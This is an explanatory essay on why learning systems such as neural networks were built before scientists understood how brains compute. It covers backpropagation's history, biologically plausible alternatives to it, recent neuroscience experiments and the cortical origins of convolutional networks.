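# Why powerful learning systems arrived before anyone understood how brains compute

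## Building a network and understanding one

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers. It learns its behaviour from data, in a process called training, instead of following rules that programmers wrote line by line. Such networks now prove theorems, write software and hold conversations. Human brains do these things too, and nobody can yet explain in detail how either does them.

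A result from November 2026 illustrates the gap between building a network and understanding it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day, but it is hard to read. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written paper, which Alpöge has not released, at 60,000 pages, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying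 "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Checking the proof also does not explain what went on inside Claude while it and Alpöge were finding it.

Four days later, Hashemi (2026), in *Where Does Language Originate in the Brain?*, described a new study suggesting that a region above the left ear matters for producing speech as well as comprehending language. For roughly 150 years, since the work of the German neurologist Carl Wernicke, scientists had thought that the region served only comprehension. So neuroscientists are still working out which region does what, a question that comes well before how any region does it.

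### Artificial and biological neurons

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. A common choice for f leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3 has a total of 1 − 1 + 0.3, so it outputs 0.3. A network arranges many such units in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Without f, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. In a network for recognising photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last produces a score for each possible label.

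Training sets the weights. They usually start as random numbers, so the network's first answers are useless. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the difference between the actual and desired outputs as a single number, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the unit above should have output 1 instead of 0.3, its squared error is 0.49. The slope of that error with respect to the first weight is 2 × (0.3 − 1) × 2 = −2.8, so raising the weight reduces the error. Adjusting each weight and the bias by one-twentieth of its slope, in the direction that reduces the error, changes the weights to 0.64 and −0.93 and the bias to 0.37, which raises the output to 0.72. In a network with many layers, it is harder to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and a method called backpropagation does this. The program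 repeats the step over a great many examples, and nobody decides at any point what a particular weight is for.

A biological neuron is a living cell that produces brief pulses of voltage, called spikes, which travel along a fibre to other cells. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a spike typically releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A weight in an artificial network loosely represents the strength of a synapse. An artificial unit outputs one number, while a neuron emits a series of spikes whose timing may matter as well as their rate. The first mystery in Discover's *10 Unsolved Mysteries Of The Brain* is how neural activity codes information.

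Brains also have mechanisms that the standard artificial neuron leaves out. In January 2026, Quanta Magazine reported experiments showing that astrocytes, cells biologists once thought merely supported neurons, also tune neurons' activity. In April, it described a newly found mechanism that rewires the brain after a single experience. The textbook rule that neurons that fire together wire together does not explain this mechanism.

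### Predicting, controlling and explaining

People who disagree about whether anyone understands a brain or a network often mean different things by "understand". In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), the neuroscientist Jessica Thompson pointed out that prediction, control and explanation are separate goals. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

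Researchers can train an artificial network to classify everyday sounds and then use its internal activity to predict how the auditory parts of a brain will respond. In work that Thompson cites, such a network predicted these responses better than the best hand-designed model. Critics call this "replacing one black box with another". Nobody chose the network's internal features, so nobody knows in advance what they represent, and scientists can predict the brain's responses well without learning which features of a sound it responds to.

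Control means making the system do something. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* gives the example of rodents that freeze, as if afraid, when researchers use light to switch on neurons in the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain. The experiment shows that these cells can trigger freezing, but not what activates them in ordinary life or how the rest of the brain turns their firing into that behavior.

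An explanation answers a "why" question. Thompson's standard example is a neuron's spike. Channels in the cell's membrane open and close, charged particles flow through them, and the voltage across the membrane rises and then falls back. Someone who knows this can work out what would happen if a drug blocked one kind of channel. Thompson draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who judges an explanation by whether it lets people work out how things would have gone under different conditions. Feeling that one understands is not enough, since a wrong explanation can also produce that feeling.

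Artificial networks make it unusually clear that building a system is different from understanding it. Engineers can read every weight and record every unit's activity. They can predict what a network will do on a given input by running a copy of it, and they can alter its behaviour by changing its weights, but they mostly can't explain why it behaves as it does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same contrast for the systems behind today's chatbots, which researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate in ways that are impossible with a brain. Yet interpretability, the research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from what happens inside it, remains "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

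### Marr's levels of analysis

In his book *Vision* (1982), the vision researcher David Marr gave brain science its most influential account of what a full explanation would contain, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

At the top level, which Marr called computational theory, one explains what the machine does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. These conditions together define addition, so the top-level explanation can be complete before anyone has opened the machine.

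The middle level concerns representation and algorithm, meaning how the machine writes numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or, in binary, as 100101. The choice matters because multiplication is easy in decimal and binary but very awkward in Roman numerals. With decimal digits, the register can add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds nine.

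The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors. Marr mentioned a machine built from wooden Tinkertoys that ran a standard tic-tac-toe program.

Because the levels are only loosely tied, knowing one of them thoroughly may reveal little about the others. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stressed the "why" in the top level, which many of Marr's readers pass over. They showed its use with a brainstem circuit that helps to hold the eyes in position. The circuit receives signals about how fast the eyes are moving and produces signals about where they should be. Adding up velocity over time (integration) gives position, so theorists who knew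 this could quickly infer what the neurons had to compute.

The designers of an artificial network can inspect all of its bottom level. They also know part of the top level, since they chose the task they trained it on. They don't know the middle level, because training produced a way of representing the world and a procedure for using it that nobody wrote down. For brains, even whether Marr's scheme applies is in dispute, since it covers only devices that process information. *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), published in The Transmitter as recently as December 2026, features two neuroscientists and a philosopher debating whether and how brains compute at all.

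### A short recipe with a long result

Engineers could build learning systems without knowing how the trained systems worked, because they only needed to understand the code that defined the network and how it learned. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made this argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand that code in an ordinary course. Training then sets millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that no one can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

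They attribute the difference to compressibility. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has no known summary of this sort. People have long tried to distil the game into books, but any short list of rules leaves out much of the skill. Everyday knowledge seems just as hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song has red ones, and no principle would let anyone deduce this. A system has to learn such facts from the world, more or less one at a time, and store them. When researchers tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the shrunken versions either.

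Lillicrap and Kording suspect that brains are similar. Human DNA holds at most about six billion bits, many of them redundant. Thompson puts the number of synapses in the brain at 100 trillion, or about 17,000 for every bit of DNA. Genes therefore cannot specify the strength of each connection. They have to supply rules for growth and learning, and those rules may be short enough to understand. Lillicrap and Kording advised neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

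How far the argument applies depends on whether there is a useful description between the recipe and the full list of weights. Marr thought that complex systems generally have one. A gas, for example, can be described by its temperature and pressure instead of particle by particle. Lillicrap and Kording replied that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces that go back to the animal's birth. That is a strong reason to doubt that a few variables will ever capture a brain, but a weaker reason to doubt that a more modest description is possible. No short description could contain everything a network has learned about balloons, but one might still explain how the network stores and retrieves such facts.

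Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone may find an "intermediate language" for trained networks, and that brains might even prove easier to describe, for instance if they turn out to be strongly modular. Thompson instead objects that a true explanation may be long, and that what scientists find intelligible changes as they acquire new tools and concepts, so their present bafflement is weak evidence about what they will understand later. Jeff Lichtman, a neuroscientist who maps the brain's wiring, went further when Nautilus asked him whether a complete map would bring full understanding, answering that the word "understanding" itself "has to undergo an evolution".

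### What neuroscience can and cannot explain

Brain science has still made progress. Researchers have explained how a neuron produces a spike, and they have tested that explanation in detail on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They have charted the areas of the brain that handle sight, touch and hearing, and in the visual areas they have found cells that respond to edges at particular angles. They can also explain some small circuits, including the eye-position circuit and the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of the stomach.

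In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter in 2025, the neuroscientists Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording wrote that their field "still mostly works top down", with researchers observing an effect, guessing at a cause and testing the guess. Because there are hundreds of brain regions and thousands of cell types, almost all guesses are wrong. Even celebrated findings, such as the edge-detecting cells, did not make the next discovery dramatically easier, the way the microchip did in computing. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a wiring map that is decades old, scientists lack the data to build a model that derives the behaviour of the whole nervous system from its parts.

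Boyden and Kording were arguing for a large programme of measurement, so they had a reason to stress what is missing. But others reach much the same conclusion. In *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains*, Roland (2023) considered the cell biology relatively well understood but found no theory of how brains work. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) wrote that after a decade of major advances in recording neural activity, a mechanistic theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive".

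Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, reported a study of healthy adults and of patients with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. It found that people use one brain network for language and a different one for hard logic puzzles. This is solid knowledge about where reasoning happens and that it does not require language. But researchers still don't know how the neurons in the second network get from the premises of a puzzle to its answer. They also don't know how circuits produce a sentence, or learn a new skill without losing the old ones.

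### Timeline

- **1943:** Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts publish a mathematical account of neurons as computing elements.
- **1982:** Marr's *Vision* appears.
- **1986:** David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation. In the same year John White and colleagues publish the wiring of *C. elegans*, the first near-complete connectome (a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections).
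- **2012:** AlexNet, a network for recognising images, opens the current era of machine learning.
- **2016:** AlphaGo, a program built around neural networks, defeats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2024:** The FlyWire consortium publishes the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain.
- **2026:** Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis.

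## Backpropagation and the search for the brain's learning rule

Many of the people who developed artificial neural networks were trying to explain the brain. In 1943 McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a self-taught logician, described the neuron as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs are firing. A switch that needs both of its inputs computes a logical "and". One that needs only one of them computes "or", and an input that prevents firing supplies "not". Networks of such switches can evaluate any expression built from these operations, so McCulloch and Pitts had shown one way neurons might compute. They gave no rule for a network to learn its connections, so somebody had to choose them.

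### The perceptron

In the late 1950s, the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed a learning rule for a machine he called the perceptron, which he meant as a theory of the brain. His 1961 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, is subtitled *Perceptrons and the Theory of Brain Mechanisms*. A perceptron's output unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. The rule adds each input to its weight after a wrong no and subtracts it after a wrong yes. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gets every example right, the rule will reach such a set after a finite number of corrections.

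For some very simple tasks, no such weights exist. Suppose a unit should output yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is the bias, b, so b must be zero or less. Each input alone has to bring the total above zero, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these inequalities and subtracting b from both sides gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. The left side is the total with both inputs on, and −b is at least zero, so the total is above zero and the unit wrongly outputs yes.

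Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out many limits of perceptrons in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), and many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" behind the research but objected to that reading. The book's negative results concerned networks with one trainable layer, and more than half of the book described what perceptrons could do.

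A middle layer solves the problem. One middle unit can detect when at least one input is on, and another can detect when both are. The output unit then turns on when the first is active and the second is not. Rosenblatt's machines had middle units, but people set the connections into them by hand. Training those connections is harder because the examples specify the correct output but not what the middle units, known as hidden units, should do. Working out how much each connection contributed to an error, and how it should change, is called the credit assignment problem.

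### Boltzmann machines

In the early 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, a psychologist by training, and Terrence Sejnowski, a physicist who had moved into neuroscience, found a solution that they thought the brain must use. In their Boltzmann machine, units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights of the two-way connections between them. Leaving out biases, every overall pattern of activity has an energy:

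E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here s is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, and the sum runs over all connected pairs. Patterns with low energy occur more often.

The machine learns in two phases. In the first, the training data hold the visible units fixed while the hidden units settle, and the machine records how often each pair of connected units is on together. In the second, it runs freely and records the same thing again. Each weight then changes in proportion to the difference:

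Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩free)

The angle brackets stand for averages, and ε is a small step size. If two units are on together 60% of the time with data present and 40% of the time without, the connection between them gets stronger. The same rule applies to hidden and visible units. It uses only the activity of the two units a connection joins, which could plausibly be available at a synapse. However, learning is slow because the machine needs a long time to settle in each phase before its averages are reliable.

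In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said the algorithm was so elegant that he and Sejnowski were convinced the brain had to work that way. They thought they might win the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering it, and agreed that if only one of them won, he would split the money with the other. Hinton did win a Nobel Prize in 2024, but in physics, which he shared with John Hopfield. Sejnowski turned down his half of the money because the award also covered later work, so Hinton used it to set up a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works". In the telephone interview included in the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said he didn't really know what field he was in. He wanted to understand the brain, and in trying to do so had helped to create a technology that works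 "surprisingly well".

### The 1986 paper

Powerful learning systems mostly rely on backpropagation, whose mathematics came from outside neuroscience. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the core of the method in a 1970 master's thesis about how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Paul Werbos derived it again in his 1974 Harvard dissertation on forecasting in the social sciences, and later proposed using it to train neural networks. Werbos has said that he got the idea from trying to express Freud's theory of psychic energy mathematically, but neither man was working from evidence about neurons.

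Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) demonstrated backpropagation in networks with hidden units in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with finding variants independently. One of their networks was trained to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows, it had learned to do this with just two hidden units. In each hidden unit, the weights from matching positions on the two sides were equal and opposite, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out and both hidden units stayed off. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so every pattern on that side produced a different total that only its mirror image could cancel.

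Another network learned facts about two families, one English and one Italian, whose trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to name the relatives. Rumelhart and his coauthors trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it got the remaining four right. They then inspected the weights, which was feasible with six hidden units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family, though nobody had given the network these categories.

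Papert was less impressed. A network in the same research programme had needed 2,232 training cycles to learn to detect when exactly one of two inputs was on, a task with only four possible cases. He wondered whether people should admire the machine for learning at all or notice how much training it needed. He thought researchers should ask which tasks such a machine would learn quickly, which it would learn slowly, and why.

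Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that backpropagation in its current form "is not a plausible model of learning in brains", and suggested looking for more biologically plausible methods that would do the same job.

### Backpropagation by hand

A chain of two weights is enough to show how backpropagation works and why it seems unsuited to a brain. The units are linear, so an input x gives the hidden unit the value h = w₁x and the output the value y = w₂h. Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and the output should be 2.

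On the forward pass, h = 0.5 and y = 1. The error, output minus target, is −1. Taking half the squared error as the loss makes the arithmetic tidier, and gives a loss of 0.5. On the backward pass, the chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, called its gradient:

gradient for w₂ = error × h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

gradient for w₁ = error × w₂ × x = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

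Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and a small change to the first weight has four times the effect of the same change to the second. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 increases the output to 1.02 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4802. That drop is about twice the change in the weight, which matches the gradient for w₁. If the training program raises each weight by a tenth of the size of its gradient, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05 and the output rises to 1.435.

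A program could also find every gradient by nudging the weights one at a time, but a network with a billion weights would then need a billion extra forward passes for each step. Backpropagation computes one error for each unit and reuses it for all the weights that lead into that unit. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) explains that finding all the gradients this way takes about as much computation as a single forward pass. To find a hidden unit's error in a larger network, backpropagation multiplies the error of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the weight of the connection between them, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own function.

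### Why a brain would struggle to do this

The gradient for the first weight contains the second weight. If w₂ had been −2, the output would have been −1 and the error −3, and the first weight would have needed to fall instead of rise. So adjusting the first connection correctly requires the strength of the second. A computer can look this up, but in a brain it is the strength of a synapse at the far end of another cell's fibre.

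Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, pressed this objection in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), where he called most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". Taken literally, backpropagation seemed to need information to travel rapidly backwards along a neuron's fibre from each of its synapses. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, noted that chemicals do travel backwards along these fibres, but orders of magnitude too slowly. A separate set of return fibres could carry the errors instead, but each return synapse would have to match the strength of a forward one. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Pairs of neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but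 not always, and the two connections need not be equally strong.

The error's sign is another difficulty, because the error in the example is −1 and a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. A neuron could signal a negative error by firing below its usual rate, or the brain could use separate cells for positive and negative errors, but either arrangement adds machinery that researchers would have to find in the brain.

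Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation runs forwards, stops, and then runs backwards, while the program keeps a record of what every unit did. The hidden unit's value of 0.5 has to stay available until the error arrives, and the two must not get mixed up. A brain receives new input all the time, and Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, considered it unclear whether the brain has any signal that could switch a network between predicting and learning.

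Another common objection, that real neurons send spikes rather than smoothly varying numbers, now looks weaker. A spike is all or nothing, so it has no useful slope to put into the chain rule. Engineers get round this by keeping the spikes on the forward pass and treating them as smooth on the backward pass. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) cites a spiking network trained this way that labels 85.65% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The network still learns by backpropagation, so it answers only the objection about spikes.

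### Random feedback

The simplest way to avoid copying weights is to send the same reward or error signal to every neuron, roughly as the brain does when it releases dopamine. Each synapse can then relate its own activity to overall success. But the signal also reflects what all the other neurons did, so each synapse's contribution is harder to detect in a larger network, and learning becomes very slow.

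Lillicrap and colleagues found that neurons can get individual errors without any copying. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. It works because the forward weights gradually change to suit the random ones. In the two-weight chain, if the feedback weight is −0.7 when backpropagation would use 2, the first weight initially moves the wrong way. With small steps, the output sinks from 1 to about −1.5. By then the first weight has turned negative, making the hidden value negative, which pushes the second weight down until it is negative too and the feedback has the right sign. The weights end up at roughly −2.1 and −0.95, which multiply to the target of 2.

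On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Feedback alignment's error rate rose only to 2.4% after the researchers randomly deleted half of the forward connections and half of the feedback connections.

These were small networks and an easy task. Al Mubasher and Awad report that on ImageNet feedback alignment reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Newer methods do much better by letting the feedback weights learn too, so that they come to match the forward weights without being copied from them. In one 50-layer network, backpropagation had an error rate of 22.9% on ImageNet, compared with 23.4% and 23.9% for two of these methods, Weight Mirror and Kolen–Pollack learning. In September 2026 a team led by the University of Bern announced a version for spiking networks. According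 to the university's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), it uses random fluctuations in the neurons' activity to reveal mismatched connections, which lets distant synapses align without communicating directly. So Crick's objection, at least in its original form, has a workable answer in simulations. The simulations don't show that brains align their synapses this way, and these methods still need something to compute the errors and deliver them.

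### Predictive coding

In the theory of predictive coding, the network's own activity produces the errors. Each unit that holds a value is paired with another that holds the difference between that value and its predicted value. Training the two-weight chain involves fixing the output at its target of 2 and letting the hidden value settle. The input predicts a hidden value of 0.5, but an output of 2 would require a hidden value of 1. The hidden value settles at 0.9, where the pulls from the input and the output balance. Its error is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the error at the output is 2 − (2 × 0.9) = 0.2.

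The hidden error is twice the output error because the second weight is 2, as it would be under backpropagation. Each weight now changes in proportion to the activity below it multiplied by the error above it, which gives 0.4 for the first weight and 0.18 for the second. Both methods raise both weights, but the ratio of the first change to the second is about 2.2 to 1 here and 4 to 1 under backpropagation.

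In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (2017), Whittington and Bogacz cautioned that predictive coding converges to backpropagation only as the activity of the error units approaches zero, a level that spiking neurons might not be able to represent reliably. The design also pairs each error unit with one value unit, and they knew of no evidence for such one-to-one pairs in the cortex. The network is also slower to use because signals pass through the error units on the way up, crossing 2L − 1 synapses instead of L − 1 in a network with L layers. Predictive coding doesn't remove the weight transport problem either, because the hidden unit still receives its feedback through a connection that has to match w₂.

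Neurons in several parts of the brain fire more when an animal sees something it did not expect. This fits the theory, but many other theories also predict it.

### Errors in dendrites

Another group of models has no separate error cells. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, collect their inputs through branches called dendrites. Some dendrites sit near the cell body, and others form a tuft at the end of a long stalk. In the dendritic error model, the tuft receives feedback from higher areas along with an inhibitory signal from nearby cells that have learned to predict this feedback. The two signals cancel when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, the difference between them is the error, which is already inside the cell whose synapses need to change.

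The inhibitory cells have to learn their predictions first, ideally before the rest of the network starts learning, and the model gives them special one-to-one connections to help. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, found a more serious problem. They trained simulated networks to imitate a randomly generated "teacher" network of the same design, adding brain areas each time. Two leading dendritic models did poorly once errors had to cross more than two areas. In at least one of them, the cancellation was imperfect, so the dendrites received false errors.

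Max and colleagues proposed a different circuit, with one set of pyramidal cells for representing things and another for errors. It needs no strict pairing of cells and no separate phases, and it performed as well as a network trained by backpropagation. But they did not address the problem of signs, and let their error cells send negative values. They also saved computing time by giving the feedback connections a noisy copy of the forward weights, although they name a learning rule that could in principle replace the copying. In the largest test, with five areas, even the network trained by backpropagation did not really use all five, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the circuit would work at the scale of a modern artificial network.

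### Learning over time

Some models encode the error as a change in activity over time. In contrastive learning, as in a Boltzmann machine, a network first settles without the right answer and then settles again with it, and each synapse changes according to the difference. Equilibrium propagation refines this idea by nudging the output only slightly towards the target. These models don't need special error cells or complicated wiring, but their synapses must weaken in one phase and strengthen in the other, so they need a signal that indicates the current phase.

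Tasks that unfold over time are harder still, because a mistake may result from something a neuron did much earlier. Engineers store the network's activity at every moment and then run backpropagation through the whole record. A method called e-prop works without this record. Each synapse keeps a fading trace of recent activity in the two neurons it joins, and a later signal from the output converts that trace into a change in the synapse's strength. Networks trained by e-prop have learned to recognise speech sounds and play the Atari game Pong, but not as well as networks trained with the full record.

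Al Mubasher and Awad compared ten families of alternatives to backpropagation and found none that avoided all of its biologically awkward assumptions while matching its scale and range. They attribute some of backpropagation's lead to hardware, since machine-learning chips are built to multiply large blocks of numbers, which suits backpropagation better than rules based on scattered local events. Brains don't run on these chips, so a rule that does badly on them could still be the one neurons use.

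### Teaching signals in the mouse cortex

Until recently there was little direct evidence that the brain sends different teaching signals to different neurons. Researchers could watch a neuron change as an animal learned, but they didn't know whether more or less activity from that neuron would have helped the animal do better, so they couldn't tell a correction from any other change in activity.

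Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and their colleagues at MIT solved this by choosing each neuron's role themselves. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* describes the experiment. They picked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and connected them to a computer. Activity in one group moved the mouse towards a sugary reward, and activity in the other moved it away. A visual display showed the mouse its progress. The chosen cells were active enough to earn an occasional reward by chance. Within a week, the mice had learned to activate the first group and keep the second quiet.

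Each day Francioni used a microscope and fluorescent indicators to record activity in the cell bodies and dendrites of these neurons. The two groups received opposing signals in their dendrites as the mice learned. When the team suppressed these signals by interfering with the dendrites, the mice failed to learn the task. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, a report from Cosyne, the field's largest conference, the neuroscientist ccli (2026) called the paper the most exciting thing they had heard about there.

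The result is hard to explain if the cortex learns only from a reward signal broadcast to every cell, since a single broadcast would not by itself push two groups of neurons in opposite directions. It also supports the idea that such corrections arrive at the dendrites. Blocking the signals prevented learning, so they probably contribute to it, though interfering with dendrites could also disturb a cell in other ways.

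The experiment does not establish that the cortex uses backpropagation. In the two-weight chain, the correction for the first weight depends on the sign and size of the second. Harnett's team had set the equivalent of the second weight in a computer, with one sign for each group, and the experiment doesn't reveal how the mouse's brain discovered which group had which sign. Feedback weights that aligned themselves, error cells elsewhere in the cortex or a process nobody has yet proposed could all produce opposing signals. The experiment also doesn't test whether the brain can pass a correction back through several layers of neurons, which is what made backpropagation so useful. Harnett said the cortex's method still had to be compared with backpropagation.

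### Whether the brain's method is worse

Hinton now thinks the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation. In Universities Canada's *Pioneer in AI seeks new kind of deep learning algorithm*, he said that the method works only if a network has a perfect model of itself, and he doubts that the brain has one. He also suggested that the brain's algorithm is "pretty good" but may not be as good as the one engineers have now. In interviews in 2023, he said that large language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know far more facts than any one person, which might mean that backpropagation is better than the brain's algorithm at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections.

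The comparison leaves out how much data each learner has had. A language model trains on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. A person has many more connections and comparatively little experience, so human learning may store knowledge less compactly to get more from each example. Hinton's argument shows that backpropagation does well when data are plentiful and connections are scarce, but an animal usually has many connections and little data.

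Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, challenged the assumption that backpropagation is the best way to assign credit. They proposed prospective configuration, in which a network first works out what its activity should be after learning and then changes its weights to reproduce that activity. The predictive coding example did this when the hidden value moved to 0.9 before either weight had changed. The order matters when one hidden unit feeds two outputs and only one of them is wrong. Backpropagation changes the weights into the hidden unit to correct the wrong output, which can introduce an error in the other. A network that settles its activity first can take the effect on both outputs into account. According to *Neuronal Actin Remodeling and Its Role in Higher Nervous Activity*, a 2025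 review, such networks learn faster and perform better on problems that animals commonly face, such as learning from rewards.

These advantages are on fairly small problems, and every leading language model still learns by backpropagation. Hinton's judgement therefore looks right so far for large-scale engineering. It is harder to assess as a claim about brains, because biologists are still discovering how synapses change. For instance, Quanta Magazine reported rewiring after a single experience, which the networks of 1986 could not match because they needed thousands of training cycles.

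## Vision and reward, where brain science and machine learning informed each other

Vision and reward are the two cases in which brain science and machine learning clearly informed each other. The networks that made backpropagation famous had a layout based on the visual cortex. In the case of reward, an equation that computer scientists wrote for learning programs turned out to describe the firing of a particular group of brain cells.

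### From the cat's cortex to ImageNet

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them patterns of light. Many neurons did not respond to small spots but fired when a bar or edge appeared at a particular angle in one small patch of the cat's view. Hubel and Wiesel called these simple cells. Complex cells also responded best to a particular angle, but they kept firing when the edge moved slightly to one side. In 1962 they proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle at neighbouring positions.

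Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this idea into a program for recognising characters, the Neocognitron, published in 1980. Its detector layers respond to small patterns, with copies of each detector covering the whole image. Pooling layers between them contain units that respond if any of several neighbouring copies of a detector responds. Later layers process the outputs of earlier ones in the same way, combining edges into corners and corners into characters.

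Pooling lets a network detect a feature despite a small shift in its position, much as a complex cell does. Suppose six pixels in a row have brightnesses 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and five copies of a detector each subtract one pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Their outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the outputs become 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. A pooling unit that takes the largest of the first three outputs gives 1 both times.

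Fukushima's detectors learned without labels, through a kind of competition. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs instead used backpropagation to train layers of repeated local detectors on handwritten digits from American envelopes. The copies of each detector shared weights, so the network had only 9,760 numbers to learn for its 64,660 connections. It misread about 5% of new digits.

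In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a much larger network of the same family, in the annual ImageNet competition. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) reports that 29 of the 38 teams in the final competition, in 2017, were more than 95% accurate.

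AlexNet's layout of local detectors, repeated, pooled and stacked, came from the cortex, and it greatly reduced how much the network had to learn. The first layer has 96 detectors with 364 adjustable numbers each, about 35,000 in all. If each of the layer's 290,400 units had its own detector, the layer would have over 100 million adjustable numbers. But the exact sharing of weights is an engineering shortcut, because each neuron in the cortex has its own synapses, and biologists know of no mechanism that copies a change at one synapse to thousands of others across the visual field.

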